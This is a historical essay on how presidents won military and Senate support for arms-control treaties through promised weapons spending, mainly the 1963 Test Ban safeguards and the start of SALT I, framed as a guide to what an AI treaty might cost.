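# Military spending promised in exchange for arms-control ratification, and what an AI treaty might require

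## Why military support for a treaty has a price

Arms control limits, by agreement between rival states, the weapons that each may build, test or deploy. In the United States, most major arms-control agreements need the Senate's consent, and presidents have repeatedly won it by promising to spend more on weapons and research that the agreement still allows. Such a promise is a compensation deal, and what it pays for, such as a bomber, a laboratory or a series of tests, is a permitted programme. Five agreements show the practice: the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, SALT I (1972) and SALT II (1979) from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996, and the New START treaty of 2010. A treaty restricting general AI (systems able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks) would probably have to pass through the same institutions, so the nuclear cases offer some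 guide to what its passage might cost.

Countries sometimes order more weapons while agreeing to reduce them. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018) argue in *The Ratification Premium* that when a president has a dovish reputation, increases outside a treaty's limits partly offset the cuts inside them, so total military effort falls by less than the headline cuts. Arsenals can also grow despite arms-control efforts. Between 1971 and 1980, the decade of the SALT talks, the United States doubled its deployed nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union tripled its own (Miller 1984, *Politics over Promise*). The talks did not prevent this growth, though that does not show they caused it, since both countries were modernising their missiles throughout the decade.

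Most of the bargaining has concerned a short list of weapons and activities:

- An ICBM (intercontinental ballistic missile) is a land-based missile that can reach another continent.
- A submarine-launched missile, or SLBM, is a long-range ballistic missile that a submarine fires from the sea.
- MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle) technology lets one missile carry several warheads to separate targets.
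- An anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, intercepts an incoming ballistic missile or its warheads.
- A cruise missile flies through the atmosphere under engine power, like a small pilotless aircraft.
- An underground test is a nuclear explosion below ground, where the surrounding rock contains most of the fallout.

### How the United States approves an agreement

The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. The president sends the signed text to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which can report it to the full Senate or hold it indefinitely, because a treaty, unlike a bill, does not lapse when a Congress ends. The Senate may amend the text, then takes up a resolution of ratification, to which senators can attach conditions. Amendments and conditions pass by simple majority, and only the final vote needs two-thirds, according to *Senate Consideration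 of Treaties* (2026), a briefing by Congress's non-partisan Congressional Research Service. Formally, the Senate consents and the president ratifies, though people commonly use "ratification" for the whole process.

If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty and 51 can attach a demand to it. A committee chairman can also win concessions by delaying a treaty, even one that hardly anyone opposes. In 1995 the Foreign Relations Committee held back START II, a treaty to cut American and Russian warheads, for most of the year. During that time its chairman, Jesse Helms, and the Clinton administration worked through a dispute over reorganising the State Department. The Senate then approved the treaty by 87 votes to 4, according to a study of treaty-making that it published in 2001.

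Most American agreements with other governments never go through this procedure. Treaties have made up less than 7 per cent of the total since the Second World War era, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part I)* (2023). Congress can instead authorise an agreement by ordinary law, such as a joint resolution, which needs a simple majority in each house. The president can also make an agreement under an earlier treaty or on presidential powers alone, or make a political commitment that has no legal force. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight and Related Issues Concerning International Security Agreements* (2012) acknowledges that an administration choosing among these forms may well consider whether it can win two-thirds of the Senate.

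For arms control, the choice of legal form is narrower. A 1961 law, reproduced in its current form by FindLaw, bars the government from using any statute to commit the country to limiting its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except by treaty or with further legislation from Congress. A president can therefore still seek a joint resolution, as Nixon did for the SALT I Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) advised the White House that Congress could authorise changes even to an existing arms-control treaty without the Senate's separate consent. The Senate has nevertheless tried to protect its two-thirds vote. When it approved a ban on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, and several treaties after it, it added a declaration that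 future arms-control agreements should come to it as treaties.

Presidents have sometimes reduced weapons without a vote. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States was withdrawing non-strategic nuclear weapons from its ships and from deployment overseas, and Soviet president Mikhail Gorbachev reciprocated in early October. Bush had neither consulted the Senate nor told it beforehand, and because he needed no vote, he had no senators to compensate. But the next president can reverse a voluntary step like this, and Congress still controls the money. From fiscal year 1998 it barred spending, until START II came into force, to retire weapons that the treaty would eliminate.

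### Officers without a vote

The Joint Chiefs of Staff are the heads of the armed services and their chairman. By law they advise the president, the National Security Council and the secretary of defence, as the Senate Armed Services Committee notes in its questions to a military nominee. They don't vote on treaties, but they testify on them, and their testimony can help a president or do real damage. When New START reached the Senate in May 2010, the chairman, Admiral Mike Mullen, spoke for all the service chiefs in urging senators to approve it, as Garamone reported in *Mullen Calls Treaty Ratification 'Right Thing to Do'* (2010).

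Ten years earlier, by contrast, the Joint Chiefs had told the Senate Armed Services Committee that they were uncomfortable with going below 2,000 to 2,500 deployed strategic warheads. Russia wanted a START III treaty that would bring each side down to 1,500. According to the Arms Control Association's *Joint Chiefs of Staff 'Uncomfortable' With Start III Reductions Below 2,000-2,500*, the testimony appeared to deprive the Clinton administration of one of the few things it could offer Moscow in return for changes to the 1972 treaty on missile defences. The hearing took place less than two weeks before a summit in Moscow, and there was not yet a START III treaty to vote on.

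Senators defer to the Joint Chiefs largely because they cannot easily check a treaty for themselves. The weapons and the methods of verifying limits on them are technical, and the president, who knows more than most legislators, is also asking for their votes. Kreps and colleagues therefore treat the Joint Chiefs' backing as a signal to senators, necessary for ratification though not always sufficient. Voters seldom offset the Joint Chiefs' influence. Just before the vote on New START, most Americans supported the treaty, but 83 per cent told Pew pollsters that they had heard little or nothing about it. A wavering senator can defend a no vote alongside the Joint Chiefs as a matter of military judgement, but will have to answer for a yes vote against their advice if the other side cheats.

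Steven Miller, then assistant director of a security-studies centre at Harvard, explained in a 1984 article how this influence puts a price on military support. He argued that domestic politics had stunted arms control as much as any other obstacle, including Soviet obstinacy. The difficulty begins in the executive branch, where departments bargain over what to propose. Few Pentagon offices gain anything from arms control, because the Pentagon provides security by supplying weapons and military options, while a treaty seeks security by removing some of them. The president will later need the military's endorsement in the Senate, so its objections carry great weight while the negotiating position is being drafted. Officials who lose the argument at that stage can take it to Congress, where a third of the senators plus one can block a treaty.

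A president can win military support for a treaty by leaving out whatever the military most wants to keep. Miller cites Kennedy, who wanted to end all nuclear tests but settled for less when he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs, and Nixon, who did not pursue a ban on MIRVs in SALT I partly because winning over the Pentagon would have required too many concessions. The MIRV case is disputed. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, blamed the Soviet side for the lack of serious talks, while the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, concluded with regret that Washington had never seriously tried.

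The other way to win military support is to promise programmes that the treaty does not cover. Miller wrote that critics inside the government "will usually have to be paid for their public support of the treaty", and cited SALT I, for which the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs made new strategic weapons a fairly explicit condition of their endorsement. He also counted trading over military programmes among the ordinary means of securing senators' votes. Kreps and colleagues use the term "ratification premium" for the extra concessions that a president with a dovish reputation makes to legislators, beyond anything the Joint Chiefs have received.

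Miller wrote that military support "is thought to be, and probably is, crucial". The Joint Chiefs had generally endorsed the agreements that presidents signed, having won what they wanted during the drafting, so he had no series of treaties they had opposed from which to judge how the Senate would vote against their advice. This uncertainty may not affect the price much, because a president who believes that the endorsement is indispensable will pay for it whether or not the belief is true. Presidents can limit what the Joint Chiefs ask to some extent, because they appoint them and can often choose officers who think as they do. Miller thought the obstacles also had a benefit, since they protect the country from bad agreements. He suspected that Soviet leaders faced something similar. Soviet officials had told the Carter administration privately that Leonid Brezhnev "spilled political blood"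 to get an earlier accord.

He concluded that only modest agreements would survive the whole process, which was discouraging for supporters of arms control. He suggested relying more on quiet consultation and unilateral steps, which avoid much of the domestic fight, as Bush's 1991 withdrawals later did.

### Promises at home, chips abroad and conditions in the resolution

People often confuse compensation deals with bargaining chips, because both involve buying weapons in the name of arms control. In a compensation deal, the president makes a promise to a domestic audience, either the Joint Chiefs or senators, to fund a weapons programme that the treaty does not restrict. A bargaining chip is a weapon that a government funds so that a foreign rival will make concessions to get rid of it. The simplest test is what should happen to the weapon if the treaty succeeds. A bargaining chip should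 be eliminated or reduced to fit a limit, while a weapon promised as compensation should still be built.

The usual example of a bargaining chip is Safeguard, an American anti-ballistic missile system unrelated to the test-ban Safeguards of 1963. In 1970 the Nixon administration told Congress that it needed the system to trade in the SALT talks, and in 1972 the ABM Treaty limited each side to two defensive sites. Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, doubts that the offer to trade Safeguard was what secured Soviet agreement. The system had survived in the Senate in 1969 only on the vice-president's casting vote, which Soviet leaders probably knew, and they may also have worried about the cost and feasibility of missile defence. Woolf is even more sceptical about the MX, a large ICBM that a presidential commission recommended in 1983 partly as something to trade for cuts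 in heavy Soviet missiles. She finds no evidence that the Reagan administration ever planned to cancel it, and the START treaty of 1991 did not restrain it. Calling the MX a bargaining chip helped to sustain support in Congress for a weapon that nobody was offering to give up, and a compensation deal has an uncomfortably similar effect.

Cooper (2025), a former Pentagon arms-control official, defends the idea in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?*. He credits limited arms racing with an important part in three Cold War treaties, though he allows that cause and effect are hard to sort out. He recommends that the United States deploy 25 to 50 more nuclear weapons on its existing missiles once New START expires in February 2026, to give Russia and China a reason to negotiate. That month the Senate Armed Services Committee took testimony on a rivalry without treaty limits, in *Strategic Competition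 in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment* (2026). Cooper intends the extra weapons as leverage against Russia and China, but they would be compensation if a president promised them to senators in return for their votes and the resulting treaty allowed them.

A condition is a term that the Senate writes into its resolution of ratification. The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) describes the different types. A reservation changes what the treaty legally requires of the United States, an understanding interprets the text, and a declaration states the Senate's views. Other conditions typically require the president to certify something, report on it or consult a committee. The president must either accept everything in the resolution or decline to ratify the treaty.

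Senators can demand concessions that have little to do with the treaty under consideration. In 1997 the Clinton administration needed approval for a change to the limits on conventional forces in Europe. The Senate made the administration wait until the president certified that he would also submit a separate agreement about missile defence, which some senators hoped to defeat. According to the U.S. Senate study, the administration and many Democrats objected that the demand was irrelevant but lacked the votes to remove it.

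Senators can write a compensation deal into the resolution or leave it in testimony and letters, and that choice affects how firmly it holds. In 1990, when the Foreign Relations Committee reported a treaty capping the size of underground tests, it endorsed five safeguards that the Joint Chiefs had originally proposed. It did so in a declaration, which the Senate used the following year to state its intent, as distinct from conditions "binding upon the Executive". Even a binding condition does not appropriate money. That takes a law passed by both houses, so a president who accepts a spending condition in full must still win the funds from a House of Representatives that had no vote on the treaty.

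## The four safeguards of the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty

The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed underground tests. The three governments had been trying since 1958 to ban every kind of test, but could not agree on how to check compliance. The Americans wanted inspectors in the Soviet Union to tell earthquakes from bomb tests, but Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. When the final talks opened in July 1963, Nikita Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. The negotiators turned to the three environments where they didn't need inspectors, and finished in ten days.

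The Joint Chiefs had not wanted a test ban. In April 1963 they argued that the United States could stay ahead only through an energetic programme of tests in all environments. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents, judge that the treaty would have failed if the Chiefs had opposed it at the Senate hearings. On 27 July, two days after the Moscow talks ended, their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, asked the secretary of state for help preparing for the hearings. According to a State Department list of documents, Taylor enclosed political questions that the Chiefs wanted answered. By 12 August the Chiefs had agreed on a position.

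### The statement of 12 August

The Joint Chiefs began by setting aside everything they had said about earlier test-ban proposals. In the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* they then laid down four criteria for an acceptable treaty:

1. The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, a significant lead in any militarily important area of nuclear technology that the United States could not overcome under the treaty.
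2. Successful Soviet cheating must not seriously upset the military balance.
3. The United States must be able to withdraw without undue delay if it found reasonable evidence of a violation, or if its national interests were in danger.
4. If the treaty did not completely meet the first two criteria, it must bring adequate compensating advantages elsewhere.

The treaty did badly on the first criterion. The Joint Chiefs believed that the Soviet Union led in very large weapons, was about level in the middle range and lagged somewhat in small ones. If both sides kept the treaty, the United States could not catch up in the largest weapons, while Soviet scientists could probably close the gap in small ones by testing underground. Both countries would also lose knowledge of what a nuclear explosion does to its surroundings, including missiles and the equipment meant to stop them. Neither could fire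 its existing weapons in realistic conditions to confirm that they worked. Both could still build a defence against ballistic missiles, but a poorer one than further atmospheric tests would allow.

The Joint Chiefs were less worried about cheating. Secret tests in space would be difficult and expensive, and American instruments or intelligence would probably detect tests in the air or under water, depending on their size. The Chiefs called the likely Soviet gains from cheating "a relatively minor factor", provided that the United States maintained adequate safeguards. The right to withdraw on 90 days' notice satisfied their third criterion. They worried more that the Soviet Union might abruptly abandon the treaty and begin a long series of atmospheric tests for which it had quietly prepared.

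The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in late 1958 under an informal moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with 45 tests in two months, according to *Genesis of the Readiness Program*, a history by Sandia, an American weapons laboratory. The United States fired an underground test within weeks. But a working group of the Special Coordination Committee, a White House body of the 1970s, later found that the American weapons programme had declined so far during the moratorium that a significant development test took well over a year.

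The Joint Chiefs proposed four safeguards to reduce these risks. They did not match each safeguard to a particular disadvantage, but most of the connections are clear from the order of their argument.

| Safeguard | What the Joint Chiefs wanted | Disadvantage it answered |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, to improve weapons in every area of military importance | Lost knowledge of weapons and their effects, and a shrinking American lead in small weapons |
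| B | Modern laboratories, with research programmes that would attract and keep scientists | A decline in the weapons programme like that of 1958–61 |
| C | Facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests "promptly" | A sudden Soviet withdrawal followed by a long test series |
| D | Better means, "within feasible and practical limits", of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work | Secret Soviet tests |

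The safeguards did little about the Soviet lead in very large weapons. The Joint Chiefs played down this lead, saying that they had never placed much value on weapons of the size the treaty would put out of reach and that the megaton weapons available to the United States could do the job. They were most worried about "a euphoria in the West" that would gradually make Americans and their allies less willing to pay for defence. All four safeguards are relevant to this fear, because each committed the government, while attention was still on the treaty, to continued spending on nuclear weapons work.

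The compensating advantages required by the fourth criterion were diplomatic. The treaty might deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs wrote that these possibilities offset the technological disadvantages. If they meant this, laboratories and test sites were not their only reason for supporting the treaty. But they accepted its risks only "if adequate safeguards are established", so a president who wanted their testimony had to provide the safeguards too.

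### How the demand became a promise

Words such as "aggressive" and "promptly" left the level of spending largely undefined. On 14 August the Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, a Senate panel under the Mississippi Democrat John Stennis, adopted a motion asking the administration what it would do. General Taylor and the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, replied on 23 August. Both letters appear in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), the record of a closed committee hearing that October.

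Taylor supplied criteria for judging whether the government had kept its word. The underground programme should pursue as many of the goals of unrestricted testing as feasible, at a pace that made full use of the laboratories, and the government should expand the laboratories if they could not keep up. The United States should be able to resume atmospheric testing with a proof test of a stockpiled weapon about two months after a decision to do so, a development test after three and a weapons-effects test after six. The standard for detection was the loosest, requiring whatever improvement was "both feasible and remunerative". Gilpatric adopted these criteria almost word for word in his letter, as the Joint Chiefs had recommended, so the Chiefs would later judge the administration by a standard they had in effect written.

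Henry Jackson, a Washington Democrat on the atomic energy committee, wanted firm commitments on the safeguards before he would support the treaty, and he eventually voted for it. Stennis opposed it, as did Richard Russell, the Armed Services Committee chairman to whom Taylor and Gilpatric had addressed their letters. Stennis's and Russell's committees had drawn out the detailed promises, so if the details won any votes, they were the votes of other senators.

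Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, mattered more to the count. On Monday 9 September he and Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader, suggested to Kennedy that he put his policy in writing. The president replied the next day. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, gave the Senate "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" on eight points. Four of them covered the Joint Chiefs' safeguards in different words:

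- The government would carry on underground testing "vigorously and diligently", and would provide the equipment, staff and money for it.
- It would stay ready to resume tests in the forbidden environments.
- It would expand and improve its means of detecting violations as required.
- It would maintain strong weapons laboratories, along with strategic forces able to destroy any aggressor even after absorbing a surprise attack.

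The pledge about strategic forces went beyond anything in the four safeguards. In the other four assurances, which did not concern maintaining the test programme, Kennedy confirmed that the treaty would not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, pledged to act if anyone used Cuba to get around the treaty, denied that East Germany's signature would amount to American recognition, and promised to keep developing nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes. He also wrote that he hoped for a more comprehensive ban one day and that underground testing would continue until then.

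The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009), a history of the safeguards, credits the assurances with securing Dirksen's support and, with it, the Senate's. But New Zealand's Press (1963) reported that Dirksen had announced he would vote for the treaty before Kennedy's letter arrived, and that he expected the letter to be "extremely helpful" in calming other senators. He may have known what Kennedy would write, since he had asked for the letter. Either way, he was already using it to reassure colleagues who wanted a reason to follow him.

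The letter also helped keep extra terms out of the treaty's text and the Senate's resolution. *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reproduces a floor debate on possible understandings in which a senator raised the question of wartime use. William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, answered that Kennedy had already made the point very clear. A letter was easier for the administration than a formal understanding, which might have prompted other governments to attach their own. The letter was also weaker, because it did not bind later presidents.

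The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. It needed a two-thirds majority of 66, so it would have failed if 15 supporters had changed sides. Some opponents had objections that no safeguard could meet. Frank Lausche, an Ohio Democrat, read out a long list of agreements that he said Moscow had broken, from its 1932 pact with Poland to its 1962 promise of inspections in Cuba. The Congressional Record (1963) shows that he expected the treaty to pass and would have found it more comfortable to vote with the majority.

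### What the money bought

Within weeks of the vote, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that designed, built and tested nuclear weapons, raised the year's operating budget for weapons by about 14 per cent, from $688 million to $783 million. It did not ask for a larger operating appropriation, because it had unspent money from the previous year and was buying less uranium than planned. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also considered a separate request for $17.9 million for new buildings.

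Within the operating budget, spending on tests more than doubled, from $94.0 million to $203.8 million. Most of the increase went to readiness for atmospheric tests, which the United States did not intend to carry out. That spending rose from $6.0 million to $73.2 million, while spending on underground testing, including the laboratories' part in it, rose from $88.0 million to $130.6 million. The commission told the committee that the higher figure for underground tests was essentially what it had spent the year before. By that measure, Safeguard A restored the previous level of effort after a planned reduction.

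The number of tests followed a similar course. These figures come from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, a tally of tests by country:

| Year | US atmospheric | US underground | Soviet atmospheric | Soviet underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 |
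| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 |

From 1964 to 1968 the United States averaged about 46 underground tests a year, fewer than in 1962 and slightly more than in 1963. According to *U.S. Nuclear Tests (1945-1992)*, American tests in all environments fell by about half, from 96 in 1962 to 45 in 1964, excluding joint tests with Britain. But the 1962 total was unusually high because both superpowers were making up for the moratorium.

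Underground tests grew much larger after the treaty, though their number barely changed. In the series that ran from mid-1962 to mid-1963, 47 tests released the equivalent of 585 kilotons of TNT, and the largest was 115 kilotons. Five years later, a series of 48 tests released 3,638 kilotons, about six times as much, and the largest was 1,300 kilotons, according to the list in *United States' Nuclear Tests*. The treaty seems to explain the increase, since the laboratories had previously fired their biggest devices in the open air. The main Pacific series of 1962–63 had released nearly 35,000 kilotons in 31 tests.

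Larger explosions needed a larger test site, and at the October hearing the commission described plans to use Pahute Mesa, a remote part of Nevada where it thought it could test explosions of up to a megaton. General Austin Betts, who ran the commission's military division, did not expect a megaton blast to damage Las Vegas, though people there would feel it. A recent test had swayed the upper floors of an unfinished building in the city. Craig Hosmer, a California Republican, warned that congressmen would soon ask about Hoover Dam.

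The laboratories' capacity, rather than money, probably limited the pace of testing. Glenn Seaborg, the commission's chairman, called the planned number of tests an upper limit that the laboratories might not want to reach. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, promised to do all the testing that made sense but refused to fire shots that his staff had not thought through. John Foster, his counterpart at Livermore, said that schedules always slipped because each experiment raised new questions. Taylor had called for a pace that used the laboratories fully, and by their directors' accounts, testing was close to that pace.

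The building programme shows how a safeguard could also revive requests that had been rejected on their merits. The twelve projects included a $5.9 million radiochemistry building at Livermore, a $3.8 million development laboratory at Sandia, a cafeteria extension and an electricians' workshop. The president's budget office had earlier refused Los Alamos the occupational health laboratory on the list, and the commission had cut the cafeteria, the workshop and two other items as low priorities. Hosmer asked Betts why the health laboratory had suddenly become necessary. Betts answered that the country had made a conscious decision to show laboratory staff "that weapons work is still important to this country". He agreed with Hosmer that the purpose was partly psychological, to give leading scientists "eyeball evidence" of support.

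This made some sense, because Safeguard B was meant to persuade scientists to stay. But the new buildings added less than 4 per cent to what the government had already invested in the laboratories: $226 million at Los Alamos, $118 million at Livermore and $122 million at Sandia.

Spending on detection is harder to trace, because most of it was the Pentagon's, and the Pentagon had still not given the committee its plans or costs by 19 November. A group of committee members toured listening stations around the world that autumn. They came back more confident that the United States would catch a violation, but asked for improvements to the system in a classified report. The best-known addition was the Vela satellites, which watched for nuclear explosions in space. The Pentagon had started the project in 1959 and the first pair went into orbit in October 1963, about a week after the treaty took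 effect, so the safeguard can at most have helped to sustain it.

Hosmer thought the effort was too small. He estimated that the safeguards needed about $1 billion in capital spending and $250 million a year after that, far more than the plans before the committee provided. He also complained that he knew of nobody in overall charge of them. Congress had obtained clear promises without settling how much they should cost, so the amount could be disputed in every later budget.

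### Preparing for tests that never took place

Safeguard C produced the most elaborate programme of the four. The commission planned to spend $121 million over 20 months preparing to resume atmospheric testing, and $20–25 million a year after that to stay ready. The largest item, about $37 million, was for rockets and instruments for high-altitude tests. Another $28 million was for tests of new weapon designs, $18 million for aircraft equipped to measure explosions, and $22 million for construction at Johnston Island and elsewhere in the Pacific.

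Johnston Island, on an atoll about 700 nautical miles from Honolulu, had been a launch site for nuclear tests in 1958 and 1962. It was too small for the new plans, so the Pentagon set aside about $42 million more for work there, mostly to enlarge the island with material dredged from the seabed. Kennedy had told reporters in August, before the Senate voted, that two dredges were already at work.

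The Air Force converted three jets of the Boeing 707 family into flying laboratories, one for each of the weapons laboratories, and based a special unit at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico. Every year from 1964 to 1968, a joint task force rehearsed resuming nuclear tests in the Pacific. B-52 bombers dropped casings filled with equipment that simulated the magnetic and radiation effects of a nuclear blast, and the flying laboratories recorded the results. The 1967 exercise involved 971 people, including 170 from Sandia.

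Between exercises, the crews got some of their practice on scientific flights. In 1965 one aircraft carried 27 Sandia staff to the South Pacific for a solar eclipse. The following year a crew followed the moon's shadow off Brazil at 600 miles an hour, which extended totality from less than two minutes to just over three. Other flights studied the aurora and cosmic rays. These trips kept people and instruments in working order, but they also suggest that the programme had little else to do.

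The government gave up this readiness in stages. In October 1969 the commission and the Pentagon cut the budget, stopped the joint exercises and accepted a slower return to testing. They made deeper cuts in 1974. In January 1976 President Ford rewrote Safeguard C to require only a "basic capability" to resume atmospheric tests, removing the word "promptly". The Congressional Research Service gives three reasons: underground tests had answered many of the questions that atmospheric tests were meant to settle, a return to open-air testing would probably have been unpopular, and staying ready was expensive. Sandia's history dates the end of the programme to 1975, before Ford's formal decision.

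The promise to stay ready for atmospheric testing outlasted the readiness programme by almost two decades. The Joint Chiefs of Staff kept reporting on all four safeguards, and sent the defence secretary their fifteenth assessment in July 1977. *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980), a Joint Chiefs document, records that they rated support for atmospheric readiness "adequate", by then a much easier standard to meet, and support for underground testing and the laboratories only "marginally adequate". In 1993, with the Cold War over, Congress barred any funding to maintain a capability for atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union had kept to the ban on atmospheric testing until it dissolved. The readiness programme may have helped deter it from leaving the treaty, but there is no evidence of this in the record.

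### Whether the safeguards defeated the treaty's purpose

The strongest claim for what underground testing achieved came from Carl Walske, the Pentagon's senior official for atomic energy. Discussing two new missiles with MIRVs, the submarine-launched Poseidon and the land-based Minuteman III, he said in 1971 that without the tests since 1963 the country would have had systems at best a fraction as effective against defended targets. He also said the tests had given it reliable knowledge of how vulnerable its missiles were in flight, and the possibility of an effective missile defence.

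Walske had every reason to praise the programme, since he was responsible for it. But his account fits the tests' growing yields, and critics of the treaty's results largely agree with him about what the testing did. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to develop nuclear arms by making underground tests routine. Kimball and Boese say that Kennedy accepted continued testing to win the Joint Chiefs' support. Anyone who had hoped the treaty would slow the improvement of nuclear weapons could reasonably say that the administration gave up that goal in exchange for their support.

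This criticism treats three things with different causes as one. The first is that underground tests remained legal. Khrushchev's refusal of inspections would have stopped a complete ban in July 1963 even if the Joint Chiefs had supported one, though their resistance, which Miller stressed, did narrow what the president could offer. Kennedy promised to test vigorously underground, which the treaty already allowed.

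The second is the loss of public pressure for a wider ban. Kimball and Boese observe that the treaty removed the most visible and offensive part of the arms race, which weakened demands for further agreements. Ending fallout would have had this effect even if Kennedy had promised the Joint Chiefs nothing.

The third is the safeguards' influence on later policy, and here the critics have better evidence. In March 1977, as the Carter administration prepared to negotiate a comprehensive test ban, the Joint Chiefs insisted that an "aggressive, comprehensive" underground programme was essential "in keeping with the safeguards" of 1963. Kennedy had presented underground testing as something to continue until a wider treaty became possible, but the Joint Chiefs were now citing his commitment while opposing such a treaty. They also had other reasons to oppose it, including doubts about verification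 and the reliability of untested weapons, so the old promise probably strengthened their case but was not decisive.

Defenders of the bargain can point to the end of atmospheric testing by the United States and the Soviet Union, which had done the most of it. The two countries conducted 117 atmospheric tests in 1962 and none after 1963. Burr and Montford cite a government study which tentatively estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The benefit was incomplete, however. China and France refused to sign and carried out more than 70 atmospheric tests between them by 1980, and many underground explosions leaked radioactive material, as the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* notes.

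Whether Kennedy could have won Senate approval without the safeguards depends on how the Joint Chiefs would have testified. The treaty passed with 14 votes to spare, after the Chiefs had testified in favour and Dirksen had declared his support. Had the Chiefs testified against it, senators such as Jackson would have found a yes vote hard to defend, and only 15 defections would have defeated it. Kennedy probably had to promise something. It is much less clear that he had to promise everything the commission put in its budget, since the Senate approved the treaty before the budget office had settled the list of new buildings.

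Much of the testing would have gone ahead without the safeguards. The United States conducted 57 underground tests in 1962, the year before the treaty. Kennedy told the Senate on 8 August 1963, four days before the Joint Chiefs issued their statement, that underground testing would continue and that the country would be ready to resume atmospheric tests. He may have been anticipating their demands, but he was also describing existing policy. The Soviet Union, which did not need a Senate's consent, increased its underground tests from one in 1962 to 18 in 1966. Without the treaty, the laboratories would probably have tested more, because they were preparing another atmospheric series when the Moscow talks succeeded.

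In the first year, the safeguards accounted for at most roughly the extra $42.6 million budgeted for underground work, which was about a third of the revised total. Some of that increase would have followed from the treaty itself, because the laboratories moved experiments below ground that they had planned to carry out above it. No comparable figure exists for later years, so nobody can say how much of the testing that Walske credited for Poseidon and Minuteman III was due to the promise. The safeguards' effect on the readiness programme is clearer. The commission had begun some of the work for an atmospheric series it was planning, but once the treaty ruled that series out, there was little reason apart from Safeguard C to keep rehearsing for it.

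## Trident, the B-1 and the price of SALT I in 1972

Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, which together became known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no end date. It limited each country to two missile-defence sites, one protecting its capital and the other a field of ICBMs, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement was to last five years, and it capped the number of launchers, meaning missile silos on land and launch tubes in submarines. Poole (2013), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1969–1972*, an official history, gives the ceilings:

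| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

Either country could reach its submarine ceiling only by retiring older missiles, one for each new launcher above a baseline.

The agreements did not cover bombers, cruise missiles or the number of warheads on each missile, and they let both countries replace old missiles and submarines with better ones. The United States was ahead in bombers and MIRVs, which helped its military accept fewer launchers. The agreements also allowed most of what the services wanted to buy next. The Navy wanted Trident, called the Undersea Long-range Missile System until May 1972, a quieter submarine carrying more missiles with a longer range. The Air Force wanted the B-1, a supersonic bomber to replace its ageing B-52s.

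### What the Joint Chiefs asked for, and when

In November 1971 the Joint Chiefs had proposed equal totals of 2,375 strategic weapons for each side. By spring 1972 the negotiators were heading for a freeze that left the Soviet Union with more launchers. On 1 May Nixon outlined Brezhnev's latest offer at a White House meeting and asked Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about the submarine ceilings. Moorer replied that the Chiefs opposed any agreement that would leave the United States permanently inferior, but would support this one if the administration immediately accelerated Trident. On 19 May, at a briefing for hawkish members of Congress, he said that without money for the B-1 and Trident, "we could not live with this proposed agreement".

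The Joint Chiefs stated the condition on 25 May, the day before the signing. The last dispute in Moscow was over whether old Soviet submarines counted towards the total, and Moorer had advised holding out for stricter terms. General Alexander Haig, Henry Kissinger's deputy, telephoned to report the president's "grievous distress" at the Chiefs' opposition. Moorer consulted the service chiefs in a conference call. Shortly before 7 p.m. he read Haig a statement that the Joint Chiefs would "acquiesce" rather than scuttle the treaty, provided that the administration accelerated its offensive programmes and improved existing weapons.

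Haig asked for warmer wording. In a second call the chiefs considered "concur", "endorse", "consent" and "accept" before Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the head of the Navy, suggested "in accord". They had avoided "concur" because they would have had to justify it to Congress, according to *Melvin Laird and the Foundation of the Post-Vietnam Military, 1969–1973* (Hunt, 2015), the Pentagon's own history of the period. The White House got a friendlier phrase, but the condition that followed it stayed the same.

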